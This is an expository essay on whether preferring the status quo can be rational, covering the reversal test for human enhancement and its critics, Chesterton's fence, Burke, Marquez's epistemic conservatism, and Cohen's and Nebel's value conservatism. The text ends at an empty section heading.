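# Rational defenses of preferring the status quo, and criticisms of the reversal test

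## What does the reversal test ask, and is its demand fair?

People often prefer things as they are. Voters return incumbents, employees stay in the pension plan they joined in their first week, and many people who would never want humanity to become less intelligent are uneasy about making it more intelligent. A *status quo preference* is a preference for the *status quo*, the state of affairs that exists now, whether or not anyone can justify it. In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) define *status quo bias* as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Another philosopher, Jacob Nebel, thinks the bias can be rational and uses the term without implying otherwise. Bostrom and Ord suspect that status quo bias is behind much of the opposition to human enhancement, the use of medicine or genetics to improve human traits beyond what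 health requires. They use the reversal test to check this suspicion.

### The evidence for a bias

Many status quo preferences are harmless. In one experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a Swiss chocolate bar, then let them swap. About 90% kept what they had, though on average half the students should have received the gift they liked less. Bostrom and Ord don't call this bias, because the students may have grown fond of their gifts, and it isn't irrational to keep something for that reason. They put more weight on two studies in which fondness is a less likely explanation.

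For *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), the economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave a questionnaire to 486 students, most of them in the first year of an MBA. One question asked students to imagine inheriting from a great-uncle and to choose among four investments. In the neutral version, the great-uncle left money. In the others, he left a portfolio with a large holding in one of the four investments, and taxes and broker's fees on any change would be insignificant. Each student saw only one version. The percentages are the share of students who chose each investment.

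| Investment | When inherited | Neutral version | When another was inherited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk company | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| High-risk company | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Treasury bills | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |

Every investment was most popular when it was the inherited one. But some of the groups had fewer than twenty students, so only for municipal bonds is the gap between the first and last columns clearly more than chance. The questionnaire as a whole provides stronger evidence. Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled the answers and estimated that an option picked by 25% of people from a neutral list of four would be picked by 38.5% if it were the status quo.

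Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, put the inheritance question to 316 Americans recruited online. Again, people chose each portfolio most often when it was the one inherited. The effect was modest, and for the two company shares it was too small to distinguish from chance. Questions about a safety budget and a choice of college jobs also showed the bias, but a question about the color of a new car showed little or none. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is because changing the color of a car on order costs nothing and the buyer knows exactly what will arrive, whereas people considering a new portfolio or job may imagine costs and risks that the question never mentions. They could not test this explanation. If it is right, some of the apparent bias in these experiments is ordinary prudence, and Xiao and colleagues advise caution about calling the bias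 pervasive.

The other study, conducted outside the classroom, was Hartman, Doane and Woo's *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo* (1991), which examined how households value a reliable electricity supply. According to Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler's *Anomalies* (1991), it surveyed two groups of Californian customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price, including its current service. Of the customers with reliable power, 60.2% put their own service first, and 5.7% preferred the other group's service at a 30% discount. Of the customers with unreliable power, 58.3% put their own service first, and 5.8% preferred the other group's service at a 30% higher price.

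A general taste for reliability, or for low bills, cannot explain both halves of that result, but habit might. Kahneman and colleagues admit in a footnote that customers with frequent outages may have learned to cope with them, or found that they like dinner by candlelight. Bostrom and Ord also grant that irrationality is hard to prove, and they call the accumulated evidence suggestive. That evidence is about groups. Samuelson and Zeckhauser can say that more students chose municipal bonds because of the label, but they cannot say which students, and most of the students doubted that the pattern applied to them when told of it. The evidence is therefore not enough to accuse a particular person of holding a particular opinion irrationally.

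### Up, down, or exactly here

Bostrom and Ord start with a person who thinks that raising human intelligence, by some safe and affordable method, would have bad consequences overall, perhaps because people would be more easily bored or better at inventing weapons. They then ask whether it would be good to lower intelligence instead. Nearly everyone says no. A person who gives both answers believes that the present level is a *local optimum*, meaning that either a little more or a little less intelligence would make things worse. Bostrom and Ord ask the person to justify that belief. If the person can't do so adequately, they say, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

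The burden falls on the defender of the status quo because local optima are rare. If we plot how good the overall consequences are at each level of some quantity, the curve slopes at most points. Where it slopes upward, a small increase improves matters, and where it slopes downward, a small decrease does. A small change in either direction makes things worse only at a peak, and a curve that covers a wide range of levels has few peaks, so it would be a strange coincidence if the current level were at one. Bostrom and Ord note that the argument is weaker for large changes, because a wide stretch of the curve is more likely to contain a peak.

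The rarity of local optima counts against someone who defends the status quo only if nothing has been pushing the quantity toward one. A householder who objects to both a warmer and a cooler room is claiming that the current temperature is a local optimum, and nobody finds this suspicious, because the householder set the thermostat.

The test also applies only to opponents of enhancement who have judged that both increasing and decreasing a trait would have bad consequences. It doesn't apply to people who say that nobody can tell whether the consequences would be good, or to people who think altering embryos is wrong whatever the consequences. Bostrom and Ord expressly leave room for moral constraints of the latter kind.

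Bostrom and Ord allow four sorts of answer from defenders of the status quo to whom the test applies. First, a defender may argue that evolution has already tuned the trait, as it probably has the ratio of heart size to body size. Second, a defender may appeal to *transition costs*, the one-off costs of moving from one state to another. Third, a defender may argue that even if the present level is probably not the best, the possible losses from a change may outweigh the possible gains. Fourth, a defender may appeal to person-affecting ethics, on which our task is to benefit people who already exist or who will exist whatever we do. On that view, the fact that cleverer people would have better lives is no reason to create them.

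Transition costs are the easiest of these to see. Bostrom and Ord write that few people doubt the metric system is better than feet and pounds, but that it is unclear whether the United States should adopt it, because the cost of switching might exceed the benefit. An American can therefore oppose the switch without claiming that feet and pounds are best. The cost comes from switching, so it favors whichever system is already in place. Britain drives on the left and France on the right, and each country's preference for the status quo is rational because its own rule is already established.

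The argument from transition costs is limited because a country pays the cost once and collects the benefit every year. If switching costs C and brings in g a year, the switch pays for itself after C/g years. Bostrom and Ord apply this point to raising intelligence. Schools would have to rewrite their curricula, but they already do that, often for trivial reasons. Bostrom and Ord think the other three answers fail for intelligence as well. Against the person-affecting answer, for instance, they observe that almost everyone would think it foolish to lower one's own intelligence by eating lead paint. Someone who agrees should either accept that becoming a little cleverer would be good for existing people or explain why their present level is ideal.

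The test works best on arguments that prove too much. Kean Birch, a social scientist whom Bostrom and Ord quote as an opponent, had argued that if all parents had more intelligent children, the benefit would cancel out because no child would gain over any other. The same reasoning implies that if every child lost the same amount of intelligence, no child would be worse off, which almost nobody believes. The argument leaves out every benefit of intelligence except an advantage over other people, and one can see this without estimating any risks.

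### Attempts can fail

Most real disputes involve estimates of risk, which the test handles poorly. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord misdescribe both the test and its burden of proof. They compare the present level with a higher and a lower one, as though people were choosing among finished results. But people choose whether to *attempt* a change, and an attempt can fail and leave things worse than before. Clarke would have the test compare attempts instead.

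In the original test, the defender must explain why changing the quantity could not improve our position. In Clarke's corrected version, the defender need only show that trying to change it, up or down, is more likely to harm than to help. A defender can do that while admitting that a higher level would be better. Suppose a successful increase would bring 10 units of benefit, a failed attempt would do 40 units of harm, and three attempts in four succeed. The expected gain is 7.5 and the expected loss is 10, so it is sensible to leave things alone, even though everyone knows the present level is far from a local optimum.

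In that example, the attempt is three times as likely to help as to harm, but it is still a bad bet. So "more likely to harm than to help" is not quite the right standard either, because the size of the harm matters as much as its probability. A defender who showed only that small setbacks were more common than large successes would have given little reason to keep the status quo.

Bostrom and Ord's answer from risk partly covers this point. They accept that uncertainty favors the status quo when the expected losses exceed the expected gains. But the uncertainty they discuss is about what society would be like after the change, because they stipulate that the method is medically safe. That assumption rules out one of the most common ways a medical intervention goes wrong. Clarke's correction therefore matters less in their imagined case than in decisions about real treatments, where it matters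 a good deal because nobody can stipulate safety and the probability of failure is in dispute.

Clarke's other complaint is harder to answer. Often nobody has good evidence about how likely an attempt is to backfire, so people rely on intuition. An enthusiast who feels that the risks are small will conclude that the attempt is worthwhile, while a skeptic who feels that they are large will conclude that any change is likely to do harm, which meets the burden of proof. Both have applied the test honestly, and neither has changed their mind. This is awkward because Bostrom and Ord introduced the test to decide between people whose intuitions differ. They are aware that the estimates may be biased, and devised a second thought experiment, the double reversal test, partly for that reason.

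The bias could also run the other way. Bostrom and Ord mention that opponents might accuse them of favoring the new, and Hofmann (2020), in *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science*, calls that tendency "progress bias". The reversal test has no step that would detect it, because someone who thinks that more intelligence would be better and less would be worse never has to explain anything.

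Bostrom and Ord illustrate the difficulty by imagining a tribe of *Australopithecus*, small-brained relatives of early humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to the modern human level. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, science, or most of what we now enjoy because of our intellect. Bostrom and Ord suggest that we may also be missing goods we cannot imagine, and that uncertainty about the results therefore counts in favor of enhancement.

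Clarke's distinction applies here. The reader knows that the change worked, being one of its results, but the tribe does not. It has to consider an attempt that might leave its members sick, infertile, or clever in some way that wrecks their life together. On the evidence they have, they could reasonably refuse, even if they would miss Mozart. They also could not have foreseen the atomic bomb, so they are ignorant of possible harms as well as benefits. And the jump from *Australopithecus* to modern humans is about as large a change as anyone could propose, and Bostrom and Ord themselves say the reversal test gives a less definite verdict on changes of that kind. The example does support the more modest point that it is easier to imagine what a change might destroy than what it might create, so a defender of the status quo who cannot think of any benefits should not conclude that there are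 none.

### Is a human trait like a dial?

The discussion so far has assumed that intelligence is a quantity that can go up or down. In *Neoliberalising Bioethics*, a reply to Bostrom and Ord, Birch (2008) denies that they are entitled to assume this. Birch says that raising intelligence may be bad for a different reason than lowering it, since enhancement might threaten equality while deliberate impairment would threaten justice. On this view, placing both on one scale treats different wrongs as the same.

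Bostrom and Ord can accept that a person has different reasons for opposing each change. Their argument requires only that the person judges both changes to be worse overall. Two unrelated objections might well both favor the present level, but that coincidence needs explaining, and Birch's example offers a possible explanation. If the rich buy enhancement first, the inequality comes from the change and not from the new level, much as the cost of new road signs comes from going metric. It would arise whatever level society started from. This answers the test, but it is an objection only to unequal access and would no longer apply if everyone received the treatment together.

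Nordmann (2007), a philosopher and historian of science, goes further in *If and Then*. He complains that much of the ethics of new technology treats remote possibilities as though they were about to happen, and he regards the reversal test as an example. He says Bostrom and Ord offer a false choice between believing that human nature cannot be improved and endorsing cognitive enhancement. He also says they reverse the burden of proof. People who wanted action on global warming had to produce evidence that the threat was real, whereas here people who decline to prepare for an unknowable future must justify themselves. Nordmann compares this to creationists demanding absolute proof from biologists.

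Neither charge fully succeeds. People can oppose a change because of its transition costs without believing the present level is optimal, and Bostrom and Ord offer this argument themselves, so there are more than two options. The burden falls on people who have asserted that the consequences would be bad, and asking them for their reasons is hardly what creationists do. Nordmann's objection is stronger if someone uses the test to demand support or money for research. A person can decline to give either without asserting anything about the consequences, and the rarity of local optima is then irrelevant.

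Nordmann's deeper objection is that a human being is not a collection of parameters that each either are or are not at their best value and can be improved separately. He means this partly as a point about history, since people judge from within a particular situation that they did not choose and cannot treat as one setting among many. The objection can also be read more simply as a point about how traits interact. A much stronger memory might be good for someone who forgives easily but torment someone who does not. Several traits may suit one another so well that changing any one alone makes things worse, even though changing them together would make things better.

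That would explain how a trait could be at a local optimum without being at its best possible value, and it is a serious reason for caution about altering one trait by itself, but it does not settle the matter for intelligence. People already differ widely in intelligence, and their other traits have not been adjusted to match. As Bostrom and Ord point out, clever children often grow up with less clever parents. This may cause trouble in a few families, but nobody concludes that the children should have been born less intelligent. If a small increase upset a balance between traits, we would expect to see harm in people who are already slightly above average. This evidence does not cover increases beyond the levels humans have had so far, because nobody has lived with them.

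### What a failed answer proves

If a defender of the status quo has no answer to the test, Bostrom and Ord at first conclude only that we have reason to suspect bias. In their summary, they go further, concluding that if our judgment changes after the test, it was "in fact affected by status quo bias", and that the "indictment" stands where opponents cannot answer. They conflate the claims that a bias caused the preference, that the preference lacks justification, and that the status quo is not the best state available.

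The reversal test most directly concerns whether defenders of the status quo can justify their position. It reveals a commitment they may not have noticed and requires them to give reasons for it. If they give none, that is good evidence that they have no adequate reasons, or at least none they can readily state.

The test provides much weaker evidence about what causes a preference. A person may oppose cognitive enhancement because of a bad argument in a newspaper, loyalty to a teacher, or a vague fear of doctors. None of these is a preference for something because it is the status quo. A person who changes their mind after the test may simply have met a new consideration. Even proving the cause would not settle whether the preference is justified. Someone might oppose the metric system out of attachment to inches, then read a careful estimate of the cost of conversion and hold the same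 opinion for a good reason.

To find out whether the status quo is the best state, one has to study the quantity itself and what happens when people try to change it. Questioning defenders of the status quo can't settle this, because an American who resists conversion to the metric system may be justified even though the metric system is better, and a defender who can give no reasons may happen to be right.

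## When is the survival of a practice a reason to keep it?

The reversal test puts the burden on defenders of the status quo because local optima are rare. But sometimes a search for one has already taken place. People set up most institutions for a reason, and later generations had chances to change them. Natural selection similarly filtered variations in the human body. The survival of a practice may therefore be a reason to hesitate before abolishing it, even if its defenders can't say what it is good for.

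### Chesterton's fence

The best-known statement of this idea is in G. K. Chesterton's essay "The Drift from Domesticity", in *The Thing* (1929). He imagines a fence across a road. One reformer sees no use in it and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer tells him to go away and think, and says that once he can explain its use, "I may allow you to destroy it." *Chesterton's fence* is now the name for the rule that one should find out why people put something in place before removing it.

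Chesterton argues that people build fences deliberately, so somebody thought this one would do some good. A person who sees no point in it has probably missed something. Once he knows its purpose, he may conclude that the purpose was bad, that it has become bad since, or that the fence no longer serves it, and any of these may justify removing the fence. Chesterton thinks Joan of Arc had a better claim than most to give up skirts, because she knew why women wore them.

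The rule therefore sets a condition for removing the fence without settling whether it should stay. Chesterton overlooks this later in the essay. He says the family's purpose is to have parents do out of love what a state would have to pay strangers to do, and then dismisses all attempts to alter the family as "mere talk and tomfoolery". But a reformer who knows what families are for has met Chesterton's condition and is free to propose changes.

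Taken literally, the rule is also too strict. Sometimes nobody can find out why a fence was built, because the records are lost and the builders are dead, and a town that followed the rule would have to keep every such fence. How long to investigate depends on how much time and money the inquiry would take and what harm it might prevent.

### What an inquiry is worth

Suppose removing a fence has an 80% chance of gaining 10 units of benefit and a 20% chance of losing 100, because the fence may be keeping a bull off the road. The expected value of removing it at once is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. Now suppose an inquiry would use up 2 units but establish for certain whether there is a bull. The reformer would then remove the fence only if there were no bull, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6. The table compares these choices with leaving the fence alone without inquiring, which has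 a value of 0 whether or not there is a bull.

| Possible loss | Cost of inquiry | Remove at once | Inquire first | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | −12 | 6 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 20 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 100 | 9 | −12 | −1 | 0 |

When the possible loss is only 20, removing the fence without inquiry is a good bet, and inquiry is worthwhile only if it costs less than 4, the expected loss it prevents. Leaving the fence alone without inquiry is best only in the last row, where a mistake would be disastrous and inquiry costs more than the reformer can expect to gain. Where inquiry is the best choice, it leads to removing the fence four times out of five. Chesterton's rule usually justifies inquiry or delay, and only occasionally keeping the fence for good.

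These figures are for a conclusive inquiry. The case for keeping the fence is stronger if the reformer might look into the field and miss a bull that is there. With a possible loss of 100 from the bull and a loss of 2 from inquiring, inquiry is better than leaving the fence alone only if it would find an existing bull more than 70% of the time. So people who think an institution's purpose is hard to discover have more reason to keep the institution.

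### Burke and the bank of ages

Edmund Burke, an Irish-born member of the British Parliament, objected in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) to letting people live "each on his own private stock of reason". He suspected that each person's stock was small, and thought people would do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". *Burkean conservatism* is the view that long-lived institutions hold more practical knowledge than any one reformer.

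Burke compares government to an experimental science, which nobody can work out from first principles and which takes more experience than one person can gain in a lifetime. He therefore asks for "infinite caution" before anyone pulls down a structure that has served society tolerably well for ages. He still allows for change. He tells the French that they could have repaired the walls of their old constitution and built on its foundations, and he says treating liberties as an inheritance leaves room for improving them. He also supported the American Revolution.

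Burke and Chesterton differ over what an inquiry will find. Chesterton allows that the purpose of the fence may turn out to be a bad one. Burke praises thinkers who look for the "latent wisdom" in common opinions, and remarks that they seldom fail to find it. This should make us trust them less, because someone who finds wisdom in nearly every common opinion gives us little reason to believe that any particular one contains it.

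### A modern version

The political theorist Xavier Marquez gives a more careful version of the argument in *An Epistemic Argument for Conservatism* (2015). He argues that institutions last partly because the people living under them accept them, and that people accept them partly because they avoid outcomes those people find intolerable. What people find intolerable has some connection with what really is intolerable, so long survival is evidence that an institution has avoided intolerable outcomes. If it has avoided them in many different circumstances, that is some evidence that it will also avoid them in circumstances nobody has foreseen.

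Marquez infers only that a durable institution is tolerable, not that it is the best available or even close. He limits the argument to basic institutions such as a constitution, where nobody knows what would be best and a mistake could be catastrophic. People often know more about an ordinary law or policy, and have less to lose if they get it wrong.

He explained the reasoning with a landscape in a series of blog posts written while he was developing the argument, including *Epistemic Arguments for Conservatism IV.5* (2010). Each point on the ground is a possible political system, and its height is how well people would live under it. There are many deep valleys, a few modest hills, and one high mountain that nobody can see. A society on a modest hill has little reason to set out for the mountain unless it has a reliable way to avoid the valleys. The ground also shifts over time, so a society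 may have to move if its hill starts to sink.

### How these arguments answer the reversal test

A householder can bring a room to a local optimum by setting the thermostat, and trial and error can do the same for a quantity that nobody fully understands. Suppose a baker slightly raises or lowers the salt in her bread every week and keeps a change only if she sells more loaves. After a year, any small change will probably lose her customers. It is no coincidence that her recipe is at or near a local optimum, because she would have moved on from any other level. If someone asks why she opposes both more salt and less, she can describe this process, even if she doesn't know why that amount tastes best.

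Her answer depends on her having tried both larger and smaller amounts, noticed the results, and kept the improvements. A single past decision is weaker evidence. If she had picked the amount once, from a good cookbook, it would be more likely to be a local optimum than an amount picked at random, but nobody would be confident that it was. Most political institutions are more like that single choice than the year of trials. A country has one constitution at a time and changes it rarely, and the effects of a change are hard to separate from those of everything else that changes in the same years.

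Marquez's version doesn't require the status quo to be a local optimum. A society may know that some nearby arrangement would be better but have no safe way to find it. Clarke makes a similar point about attempts that may backfire.

In either case, the defender has answered the charge of bias by appealing to the practice's good record, not to the fact that it is in force. In the philosophy thesis *Order and the Reason to be Conservative*, Bushnell (2022) distinguishes what exists now from what long experience has established, and reads Burke as a defender of the latter. People can use this distinction to check their own motives. Suppose that last spring a government introduced a new tax and abolished a custom that had lasted three centuries. People who sincerely appeal to experience should feel no special loyalty to the tax, which is now part of the status quo but has no record, and should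 be willing to consider restoring the custom. If they would defend any practice that is in force, they are not really relying on experience.

### Has evolution already done the work?

The human body has been tested far more times than any constitution, and people whose hearts were much too large or too small for their bodies would have left fewer descendants. Bostrom and Ord accept the argument from evolution for traits like heart size, but they offer four objections to applying it to intelligence.

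Our environment has changed. A sweet tooth was useful when food was scarce but is harmful now that food is plentiful, and reading and arithmetic are now valuable skills, though our ancestors did without them. The trade-offs have changed too. A larger brain needs more energy, which once meant a greater risk of starving, and a larger head made birth more dangerous before doctors could perform cesarean sections. Evolution may also never have produced an improvement that needed several mutations at once, especially if having only some of them was a disadvantage. And natural selection favors traits that spread our genes, even if they don't make our lives go well. A capacity for cruelty, for example, may have helped some of our ancestors to reproduce.

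The appeal to evolution works only for a trait to which none of the four objections applies, and Bostrom and Ord are right that intelligence is not such a trait. But their objections don't all support enhancement equally. Cheap food and safer births are reasons to think somewhat larger brains would now have smaller drawbacks than they once did. The difference between spreading genes and living well weakens the evidence that our present intelligence is best for us, but it doesn't show whether more would be better.

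Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg later turned these objections into a practical rule in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009). Anyone who proposes to enhance a human trait should ask why we have not already evolved that way if the change would be an improvement. They accept three kinds of answer: the trade-offs have changed, evolution favors something other than what we value, or evolution could not produce the change. If none applies, the proposer should suspect a hidden drawback.

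Suppose a drug improves memory. If our ancestors lacked such memories only because the brain would have needed more food, the drug looks promising, since food is now easier to get. If they lacked them because forgetting helps people think clearly or recover from grief, that reason still applies. This reasoning extends Chesterton's rule, that you shouldn't remove a fence until you know why it was built, to traits that nobody designed. Under the reversal test, opponents of enhancement have to explain why more of a trait would be worse, and this rule adds a burden for supporters, who have to explain why we don't already have more of it.

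In *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023), a direct reply to Bostrom and Ord, Janhonen applies the argument from evolution to the status quo preference itself. He suggests that unease about change helped our ancestors avoid untested solutions whose consequences they couldn't foresee. He concludes that people who can't say why they want to keep things as they are have not necessarily made a mistake.

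That conclusion is correct, but the unease is itself an evolved trait, so the four objections apply to it too. Caution that suited a small band, in which one bad decision could starve everyone, may be excessive in a country that can try a policy in a single town. The unease may be a good reason to take longer over a decision, but it is a poor guide to what to decide. Janhonen grants that the tendency can mislead people in particular cases.

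### Practices that survive for bad reasons

Some practices last because the people they harm can't end them. Slavery persisted for centuries because slaveholders found it tolerable and enslaved people lacked the power to abolish it. A practice's long survival is therefore good evidence for keeping it only if the people it burdens could have changed it or left. Slavery is an easier case for Chesterton's rule than for Marquez's argument. Chesterton lets us abolish what was built for a bad purpose, and slavery plainly existed so that some people could profit from the forced labor of others.

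Other practices survive because nobody connects them with the harm they do. Marquez takes an example from the political scientist Russell Hardin. On St Kilda, an island off the west coast of Scotland, people are believed to have dressed newborns' cut umbilical cords with dung and the oil of the fulmar, a seabird. The first known infant death from tetanus there was in 1798 and the last in 1891. Around the middle of the nineteenth century, eight in ten children died of it. By the time anyone understood the cause, the population could not recover.

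Marquez thinks his argument implies that the islanders were rational to keep the dressing, because a community so close to collapse should not risk making things worse. This concedes too much, since when eight in ten infants are already dying, a new dressing cannot do much more harm, and a family could have tried one on a single child. If anyone had suspected the dressing, trying another would have been well worth the risk. A precarious society has reason to avoid gambles that endanger everyone, but that reason does not apply to small trials.

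### When circumstances change

A practice that worked in the past can also fail when conditions change. Marquez describes the Norse settlers of Greenland, who kept their diet and farming methods as the climate grew colder and eventually starved, though they knew something about how their Inuit neighbors fished. A practice that has survived many kinds of change is more likely to keep working than one that has survived only stable conditions, but it could still fail under a kind of change it hasn't faced before.

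Looking further back for evidence brings a different problem, which Marquez raises in *On the idea of Tolerable Outcomes (Epistemic Arguments for Conservatism V)* (2010). American political institutions have a record of more than two centuries, but its early part includes slavery and ethnic cleansing. If a defender replies that those were really different institutions, since the country has widened the vote and abolished slavery since then, the early years no longer count as evidence of durability, and the remaining record is much shorter.

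Changing circumstances are one reason to prefer Burke's gradual repairs to keeping everything fixed. The usual case for gradual reform is that small changes have more predictable effects and are easier to undo. In an earlier post, Marquez replies that small changes that each look harmless can accumulate and interact, and together do great damage. Plato worried about this in education, where the results of a bad law might not show for many years. Gradual reform is safer only if somebody checks each step and can reverse it before taking the next.

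### The costs of waiting

Delay harms particular people. Marquez observes that when a government does nothing about a recession, the harm falls on people such as the unemployed. In the fence example, the harm done during the inquiry must be counted too. If the blocked road does the village 1 unit of harm a month, and the reformer needs five months to learn whether there is a bull, the wait does 5 units of harm, not counting the expense of the inquiry itself. With a possible loss of 20, removing the fence at once would have been better. The people who call for further study are often not the ones harmed by the delay, so they have little incentive to hurry.

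Change may also bring unexpected gains. Suppose there is no bull in eight cases out of ten, and in one of those eight the open road attracts trade worth 200 instead of 10. If a bull would cause a loss of 100, removing the fence at once is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.1 × 200 − 0.2 × 100, a gain of 7 instead of the earlier loss of 12. An inquiry costing 2 raises the gain to 25. The possibility of a large gain therefore defeats the case for leaving the fence alone, but it is still worth checking for the bull first.

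A defender might reply that most random changes to a working machine damage it, so the unexpected effects of a change are more likely to be bad. This is a fair point about something that long trial and error has improved, though reformers seldom make changes at random. A cautious person also has to weigh the dangers of leaving things alone. Bostrom and Ord point out that greater intelligence might create new risks but might also help us deal with existing ones, such as pandemics.

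## Can it be reasonable to keep a good thing when a better one could replace it?

Chesterton, Burke and Marquez all rely on our ignorance of what an institution does or what would happen without it. G. A. Cohen, a left-wing political philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) that we may still have reason to keep what we have even when we are certain that a replacement would be better and that the change would succeed. *Value conservatism* is the view that there is reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when something of equal or greater value could replace it. It applies to paintings and friendships as much as to political institutions.

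### Things and the value they bear

Cohen opposes the idea that valuable things matter only for how much value they have. An art lover who believed this would happily exchange a Tintoretto for a slightly better Picasso, as anyone would exchange a ten-dollar bill for a twenty. Cohen thinks such a person never cherished the Tintoretto, because we can't decide to cherish something only until a better thing comes along, though we can decide to value it that way.

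The philosopher Richard Chappell sets out Cohen's argument in steps on his blog, Philosophy, et cetera. Anything with intrinsic value, meaning value in itself and not just because of its effects, is worth cherishing, and we have reason to regret the destruction of anything worth cherishing. But people who care only about the amount of value in the world have no reason to regret losing a thing if its replacement is at least as good. Cohen concludes that it is right to be biased in favor of existing valuable things. Chappell calls this the best objection to utilitarianism he has met, but he doubts the first step, because perhaps only things we are personally attached to call for cherishing.

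Cohen uses *particular value* to mean the value a valuable thing has as the particular thing it is, beyond the amount of value it bears. *Personal value* is the value a thing has because of someone's special relation to it. For example, Cohen wouldn't have wanted to trade his favorite pencil eraser, though he didn't think it was an especially good one. He also argues, more briefly, that we must accept some things as given, because wanting mastery over everything is "repugnant, and, at the limit, insane".

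Cohen's favorite example of particular value was All Souls, the Oxford college where he was a fellow. He accepts that the college can change, but says nobody should make it better at promoting research if the change would destroy its identity. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, point out that All Souls has installed plumbing and electricity and moved from quills to computers without losing its identity, whereas turning the chapel into a gym would threaten it. They suggest that identity depends on continuity of form and function, and they expect many borderline cases.

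Cohen's reason for keeping things can be outweighed, and Bader (2013), in a review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, gives a formula for when. If x is the value of the existing thing, y the value of its replacement, and Δ(x) the particular value of the existing thing, we should replace it only if y − x > Δ(x). Suppose All Souls is worth 10 and has a particular value of 3. A new institute worth 12 would not justify destroying it, but one worth 14 would, though we should still regret the loss. Cohen calls conservatism "an expensive taste", since it can mean giving up some value to keep a valuable thing. Cohen doesn't say how to determine Δ(x), which is a serious gap, because a large enough Δ(x) would justify refusing any replacement, however much better.

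The argument doesn't protect injustice, because it gives a reason to keep only what is valuable. When good and bad come together, as the pyramids and slavery did in ancient Egypt, Cohen holds that justice always comes first. This may leave his conservatism protecting less than he wanted, because he also thought it unjust for some people to be worse off than others through bad luck. McPherson argues in *Existential Conservatism* that this egalitarianism is at odds with Cohen's conservatism. If every inequality due to luck is unjust and justice always comes first, it is hard to see how Cohen's conservatism could protect a wealthy Oxford college.

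### Can desires make the preference irrational?

Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, uses Cohen's view to defend status quo bias, in Nebel's neutral sense of the term. His first argument, which does not depend on Cohen's view, concerns theories on which all our reasons come from our desires. On these theories, which are influential in economics, no preference is irrational just because of what it is a preference for. Nebel argues that economists who accept such a theory have no good basis for calling status quo bias irrational.

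Economists might say that a fully informed person wouldn't have status quo bias. Sometimes that is true, as when someone stays in a bad job because they lack information about others. But experimenters have found the bias even where the options seem equally well understood. Economists could instead stipulate that an ideal chooser ignores which option is the status quo, but that would assume the status quo is irrelevant, which is what they were supposed to show.

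People who think all reasons come from desires might also call the preference for an existing good arbitrary. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and most people think this man is irrational because Tuesday is an arbitrary exception. Nebel considers two meanings of "arbitrary". If it means that nothing about the options supports the preference, the objection relies on reasons that don't come from desires, which these critics believe don't exist. If it means that the preference depends on an artificial distinction, then "existing now" is no more artificial than "good for me", and nobody thinks it irrational to prefer what is good for oneself.

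Nebel is right that, on these theories, a basic desire to keep things as they are can't be irrational. But many of the choices in the experiments still can be. If a student imagines inheriting municipal bonds and only wants to make money, the fact that the bonds came from a great-uncle is irrelevant. If that fact changes the student's choice, the choice serves the student's own aim badly. And a theory on which status quo bias can't be irrational can't easily count indifference to pain on Tuesdays as irrational either, so it gives the bias only weak support.

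### The traffic genie

An economist might also call a preference for the status quo arbitrary because the status quo came about arbitrarily. Nebel tests this with a case he calls Traffic Genie. A genie offers the British Parliament a switch to driving on the right, with no transition costs. The genie will reverse the road signs, and drivers will wake up with vivid memories of having always driven on the right. Should Parliament still prefer the left because it is the status quo?

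Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to keep the rule of driving on the left, and Nebel doesn't disagree. But he denies that this is because the rule was chosen arbitrarily. If left-handed people had chosen it centuries ago because of a superstition, the choice wouldn't have been arbitrary to them, but Parliament would have no more reason to keep the rule now. Parliament lacks a reason because switching wouldn't destroy anything good about driving on the left.

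The case therefore limits Nebel's defense. Being the status quo is not itself a reason to prefer something. There must be a deeper reason that would disappear if the thing were not the status quo. Nebel thinks value conservatism provides one.

### Passing the reversal test

If value conservatism is true, losing an existing good is worse than missing out on an equal one. Suppose again that All Souls is worth 10, with a particular value of 3. One plan would replace it with an institute worth 12, and another with an institute worth 8. A fellow who opposes both plans seems to be claiming that 10 is a local optimum, and the reversal test requires the fellow to justify that claim. The fellow can reply that either plan would destroy the college, so keeping it is worth 13. Any existing valuable thing has this kind of advantage over its possible replacements, so it is no coincidence that the best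 option is the one we already have.

Nebel calls this a partial rescue because the reason to keep a good thing may be outweighed. It is also partial because most small changes, the kind the reversal test handles best, don't destroy anything. If All Souls bought 1% more books, it would still be All Souls, so its particular value gives no reason to oppose the purchase. A defender of the status quo has to show that a proposed change would destroy or degrade something valuable, not just alter it.

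Cohen denied that the reversal test applied to him. Chappell quotes a footnote in which Cohen says that Bostrom and Ord exclude his view near the start of their article by limiting their question to consequences. Cohen admits that replacing things would often increase the amount of value, so he need not claim that the present amount is the best available.

Nebel disagrees, because he thinks reasons to preserve things can also affect how good an outcome is. He imagines that he could save two drowning strangers by taking a lifebuoy from his mother, who would then drown. Fewer people die if he takes it, so the outcome is better by that measure. But if doing the right thing is part of what makes an outcome good, the outcome may be better overall if he leaves the lifebuoy with her. In the same way, the world may be better in one respect if we keep the things we have reason to keep.

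Cohen seems right about the test as Bostrom and Ord wrote it, but Nebel restates it to cover any preference for the status quo. Under Nebel's version, Cohen would have to justify his preference, but he could do so by citing particular value, so the disagreement makes little difference to whether he passes the test.

### Preferring x to y and y to x

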